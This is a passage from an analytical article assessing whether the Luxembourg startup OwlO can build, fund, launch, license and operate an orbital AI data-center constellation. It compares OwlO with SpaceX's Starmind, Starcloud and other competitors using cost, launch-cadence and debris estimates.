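It is also unclear whether OwlO's customers would need a megawatt. A satellite that collects 5 terabytes a day needs about 21 trillion calculations per second for simple ship detection. Ship detection for 1,000 such satellites, roughly the number of active remote sensing satellites, would take about 100 data center chips, or 40 kilowatts, if each chip performed 200 trillion useful calculations per second. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten, but even 400 kilowatts is less than a megawatt, and most active remote sensing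 satellites collect far less than 5 terabytes a day. Demand for tens of megawatts would have to come from much larger models, many more satellites or customers on the ground.

### Money and factories

OwlO would have to pay for each node before it earned anything. Building and launching 100 nodes at $16 million each would cost $1.6 billion, and operating them for five years would cost another $500 million. Starcloud had raised about $200 million by June 2026, according to isstracker.pl, and its August round added $250 million. That total of about $450 million would build and launch only about 28 of the example nodes.

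Satellites get cheaper as a factory builds more of them. A common rule of thumb in aerospace is that the unit cost falls by about 15% each time the number built doubles. If the tenth node cost $10 million, the 100th would cost $5.8 million and the 3,000th $2.6 million. Launching 3,000 nodes at $6 million each would still cost $18 billion.

An earlier Thales Alenia Space contract suggests that $10 million may be too low. In 2010 the company won a $2.1 billion contract for 81 Iridium NEXT communications satellites, each weighing about 860 kg. That is about $26 million per satellite, including development. At that price, 100 nodes would cost $2.6 billion, excluding launches.

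The same program shows that Thales Alenia Space can manage production on this scale. The first 75 satellites reached orbit in the two years from January 2017, faster than the 20 nodes a year OwlO would need to maintain a megawatt. But a subcontractor in Arizona did the final assembly, which might not satisfy customers who want a European supply chain. Building the 600 nodes a year needed for 30 megawatts would require a factory more like OneWeb's in Florida, which could build two satellites a day, though those satellites weigh only about 150 kg each.

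Time may be a bigger problem than factory capacity. European operators and manufacturers have usually taken at least six years to get from an announcement to a working constellation.

| Constellation | European connection | Announced | First launch | Service | Time to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3b | Built by Thales Alenia Space | September 2008 | June 2013 | September 2014, with 8 satellites | 6 years |
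| OneWeb | British operator | January 2015 | February 2019 | Late 2021, in northern regions | almost 7 years |
| Iridium NEXT | Thales Alenia Space was the main contractor | June 2010 | January 2017 | Complete in February 2019 | almost 9 years |
| IRIS² | EU program | February 2022 | Not yet | Planned for about 2030 | about 8 years, if on time |
| OwlO | Luxembourg startup | November 2026 | Not yet | Planned for 2030 | about 4 years, if on time |

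O3b is the closest match to OwlO. It was also a startup that wanted about ten satellites from Thales Alenia Space, and each weighed about 700 kg. In 2008 it expected to start service in late 2010. It had raised $1.2 billion by the end of 2010, but service started almost four years late. OwlO may not need as much money, because O3b's satellites fly much higher than OwlO's would and needed a large ground network.

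If OwlO took as long as the three completed constellations did, it would have its nodes working between late 2032 and 2035. It might be faster, because it worked in private before its debut and could buy much of its hardware from Edge. Axiom's two nodes took only nine months from announcement to orbit, but they flew on satellites that Kepler was already building.

### Finding a rocket

SpaceX no longer accepts new Falcon 9 bookings for flights after 2028, according to Dominik (2026), in *A New Era for Space Launch?*. It already has flights booked into the 2030s and expects the last one in the early 2030s, or sooner if possible. But new customers like OwlO couldn't book Falcon 9 flights for 2029 and 2030, when OwlO would need most of its launches.

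TechSpot's *SpaceX has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings past 2028* (2026) reports 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025, nearly half of all launches worldwide. Shared flights have been especially important for startups that can't afford a whole rocket. OwlO could still try to get a first node onto a Falcon 9 in 2028. The 2028 cutoff might also move, because Elon Musk has said SpaceX will shift its engineers and factories to Starship only once Starship flies dependably several times a week.

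Starship is still a long way from that. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites, but an engine problem cut the ten-hour mission short (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). Its payload system suits only wide, flat satellites like SpaceX's own, and Dominik writes that it is unclear when SpaceX will offer a version for other shapes. OwlO could ask for a flat node, but Thales Alenia Space would have to design it before knowing what Starship will accept. SpaceX also needs the rocket for Starlink and Starmind.

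Ariane 6 suits a company whose selling point is European control, but it flies far less often. Its tenth flight, in November 2026, carried 36 satellites for Amazon's internet constellation, according to Parsonson's *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December* (2026). SatNews reported in *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence* (2026) that a problem with a turbopump, which feeds fuel to an engine, has limited the rocket to six flights this year.

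Ariane 6's launch rate should rise, but so should demand for launches. Darth Sahara's *14 пусков Ariane 6 в год нужны Европе к 2031-му* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Europe will need 14 Ariane 6 launches a year by 2031, while current production allows only 10. Aviation Week's *ESA Sees 12 Ariane 6 Launches Doable In ’29* (2026) reports that reaching 12 a year would take a manageable investment, but going further would require harder decisions. Aviation Week's *ESA Studies Doubling Ariane 6 Flight Cadence* (2026) reports that ESA is also studying up to 20 a year because it expects a shortage.

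OwlO would compete for these launches with much richer customers. In September the rocket's operator, Arianespace, announced contracts for about ten more Ariane 64 launches, six of them for Amazon.

OwlO's first constellation needs very little of this capacity. Ten one-ton nodes might fit on a single Ariane 64, which would put them all in the same orbital plane, as a single ring requires. But a launch failure would destroy the whole constellation. The smaller Vega C can carry about two nodes, so OwlO would need five launches but would risk only two nodes on each. Dominik reports that Avio, the Italian company behind Vega C, has received many inquiries since Falcon 9 became harder to book.

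Reaching one megawatt would take about five Ariane 64 launches, then roughly one a year for replacements. This seems possible if OwlO books the launches early. Reaching thirty megawatts would take about 28 launches a year from 2030 to 2035, which is more than the highest rate ESA is studying.

### Radio frequencies and licenses

Radio frequencies are unlikely to limit OwlO's growth. Laser links don't need a radio license, so the company would need frequencies mainly to control the nodes and send alerts to the ground. Luxembourg would have to register these with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, and OwlO would need permission in each country where it used a ground station. Operators that file earlier generally have priority, so OwlO could fall behind others if it waited until all its funding was in place.

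SpaceX's Starmind license shows that a regulator can approve a computing constellation that uses very little radio. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, allowed radio only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX must coordinate with other operators and stop any transmission that causes harmful interference. It applied on 30 January 2026, according to an FCC notice (2026), and received approval on 25 November, less than ten months later.

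A small constellation from Luxembourg should raise fewer objections, but the rules are changing. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act, which would set common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact from 2030. If the law takes effect on schedule, OwlO would have to design its nodes for rules that may not be final when it orders the nodes.

### Collisions and disposal

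Avoiding collisions takes more work as orbits fill up. Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, or about 40 a year per satellite. At that rate, ten OwlO nodes would make about 400 a year, 100 nodes would make 4,000, and 3,000 nodes would make 120,000. These estimates are probably high for OwlO, because SpaceX moves its satellites at much lower levels of risk than most operators do. Still, a company with even 100 nodes would need software that decides most maneuvers automatically.

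Starmind could make this much harder. Its satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long and fly at altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). OwlO hasn't announced an altitude, but its nodes could end up among these satellites, either at the 600 km used in the examples here or in the dawn-dusk orbits popular with designers of large arrays.

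OwlO also has to remove its nodes when they stop working. ESA's standard for its own missions requires at least a 90% chance of successful disposal, and a higher chance for large constellations. At a 10% failure rate, a fleet of ten nodes would leave one dead satellite in orbit, and a fleet of 3,000 would leave 300. A dead satellite at 500 km usually falls back within several years, but one near 1,000 km can stay up for centuries.

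A one-ton satellite may not burn up completely on the way down. The usual limit on the risk of injuring or killing someone is 1 in 10,000 per reentry. If every node exactly met that limit, the chance of at least one casualty would be 1 in 1,000 for ten nodes and 26% for 3,000. At that larger scale, OwlO would have to steer its nodes toward empty ocean or use materials that burn up more completely.

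The FCC hasn't fully settled this question for SpaceX either. CircleID reports that the agency postponed a decision on whether some Starmind satellites may use alternatives to burning up in the atmosphere. The satellite operators Amazon Leo and Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected to the license. Concerns raised in the process included debris and crowded orbits.

### The larger competitors

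The biggest numbers in this industry come from applications and proposals. They say little about how many satellites a company can pay for.

| Company | Satellites proposed | Regulatory status | Funded or flown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to 1 million | Conditional FCC approval, November 2026 | Thousands of Starlink satellites; no Starmind satellite yet |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | Proposed | About $450 million raised; one small satellite flown |
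| Blue Origin | about 51,600 | Proposed | Has its own rocket; no computing satellite known |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | Application filed | No computing satellite known |
| Orbital | Not given | Not given | $5 million raised; test flight planned for 2027 |
| OwlO | more than 10 | No license announced | Funding undisclosed; nothing flown |

*FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have its first Starmind satellite working by November 2033, half the constellation in place by November 2038 and all of it by November 2040. CircleID also reports a deadline of 100,000 satellites by November 2035. These intervals match the ITU's general milestones for large constellations, so they are not evidence that the FCC expects SpaceX to succeed. Going from 100,000 satellites to 500,000 in three years would require launching about 365 a day. At 26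 per flight, the number Starship carried in September, SpaceX would need about 14 flights a day.

SpaceX could greatly exceed OwlO's capacity with far fewer than a million satellites. One 150-kilowatt AI1 satellite would have more power than OwlO's first ten nodes combined. If SpaceX reached only 1% of its 2035 milestone, it would have 1,000 satellites and 150 megawatts, five times the 30 megawatts used here for OwlO's market forecast. OwlO must therefore either expect SpaceX to fall far behind schedule or be counting only a narrower market, such as processing data that other satellites collect.

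The hardware for Starmind is further along than the constellation. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack of AI chips for data centers on Earth. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026), the adapted version fits 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the original's space. The first satellites should launch in 2027. Starmind is untested in orbit, but SpaceX has its own rockets and satellite factories, and a chip supplier committed to the design.

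Starcloud also depends on SpaceX. According to isstracker.pl, Starcloud expects Starship to be ready to launch its 200-kilowatt satellites before the end of 2028, and plans to launch smaller computers on Falcon 9 until then. Its 88,000 satellites would together have 17.6 gigawatts of power, about 176,000 times as much as OwlO's ten nodes. Starcloud's money would pay for only a tiny fraction of those satellites.

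Blue Origin and Cowboy Space have shown less. ServerNews describes Blue Origin's plan for about 51,000 satellites as an intention, while Cowboy Space has applied to the US authorities. Blue Origin can't fly its large New Glenn rocket until it repairs its launch pad, and Dominik expects this delay to push any new bookings into 2027.

Orbital is closer to OwlO in size. An investment program of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led its $5 million funding round, according to *Orbital raises $5M to build AI data centres in orbit* (Popa, 2026). Orbital plans to launch its test on a SpaceX rocket. It hasn't published the weight, solar array area or radiator area of its 100-kilowatt satellite. By the estimates in *Orbital Data Centers*, a satellite like that would need about 560 square meters of solar array and 250 square meters of radiator.

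### Would their success help OwlO?

If SpaceX and Starcloud succeed, OwlO could buy parts that other companies have already tested. In March, NVIDIA (2026) listed Axiom Space, Kepler, Planet and Starcloud among the users of its computing platforms for space missions, which include small modules that could suit a 10-kilowatt node. Wall notes that the Starmind platform could also go into other companies' spacecraft, but its 72 AI chips alone would need about 130 kilowatts, far too much for OwlO.

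Evidence on reliability would also build up quickly. In less than six months, one Starmind satellite with 72 chips would accumulate 33 chip-years, enough to set a useful limit on the failure rate. But OwlO could use this evidence only if SpaceX or Nvidia shared it. The flights might also help OwlO by convincing investors and insurers that computing satellites are worth backing.

Cheaper launches would help OwlO less, because most of a node's cost goes to the satellite and its operation. SpaceX would save at least as much on each launch, and it could also spread its design costs over thousands of satellites.

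The most direct threat may come from Starlink. SpaceX has unveiled 250-kilowatt satellites with computers on board, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026). Starlink satellites already send data to one another by laser, and SpaceX has begun supplying laser terminals to other satellite makers. If SpaceX let customers process images on the same network, it could offer much of OwlO's service as a sideline, with far better coverage than ten nodes and at a price OwlO would find very hard to match.

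That would leave OwlO with customers who won't rely on an American company at any price. Such customers exist, but other European companies, such as ReOrbit, want them too. If seven governments split the cost of a megawatt, each would pay $60 million a year, ten times its share of the first ten nodes. The governments would probably want to spend some of that money on imaging satellites and relays first.
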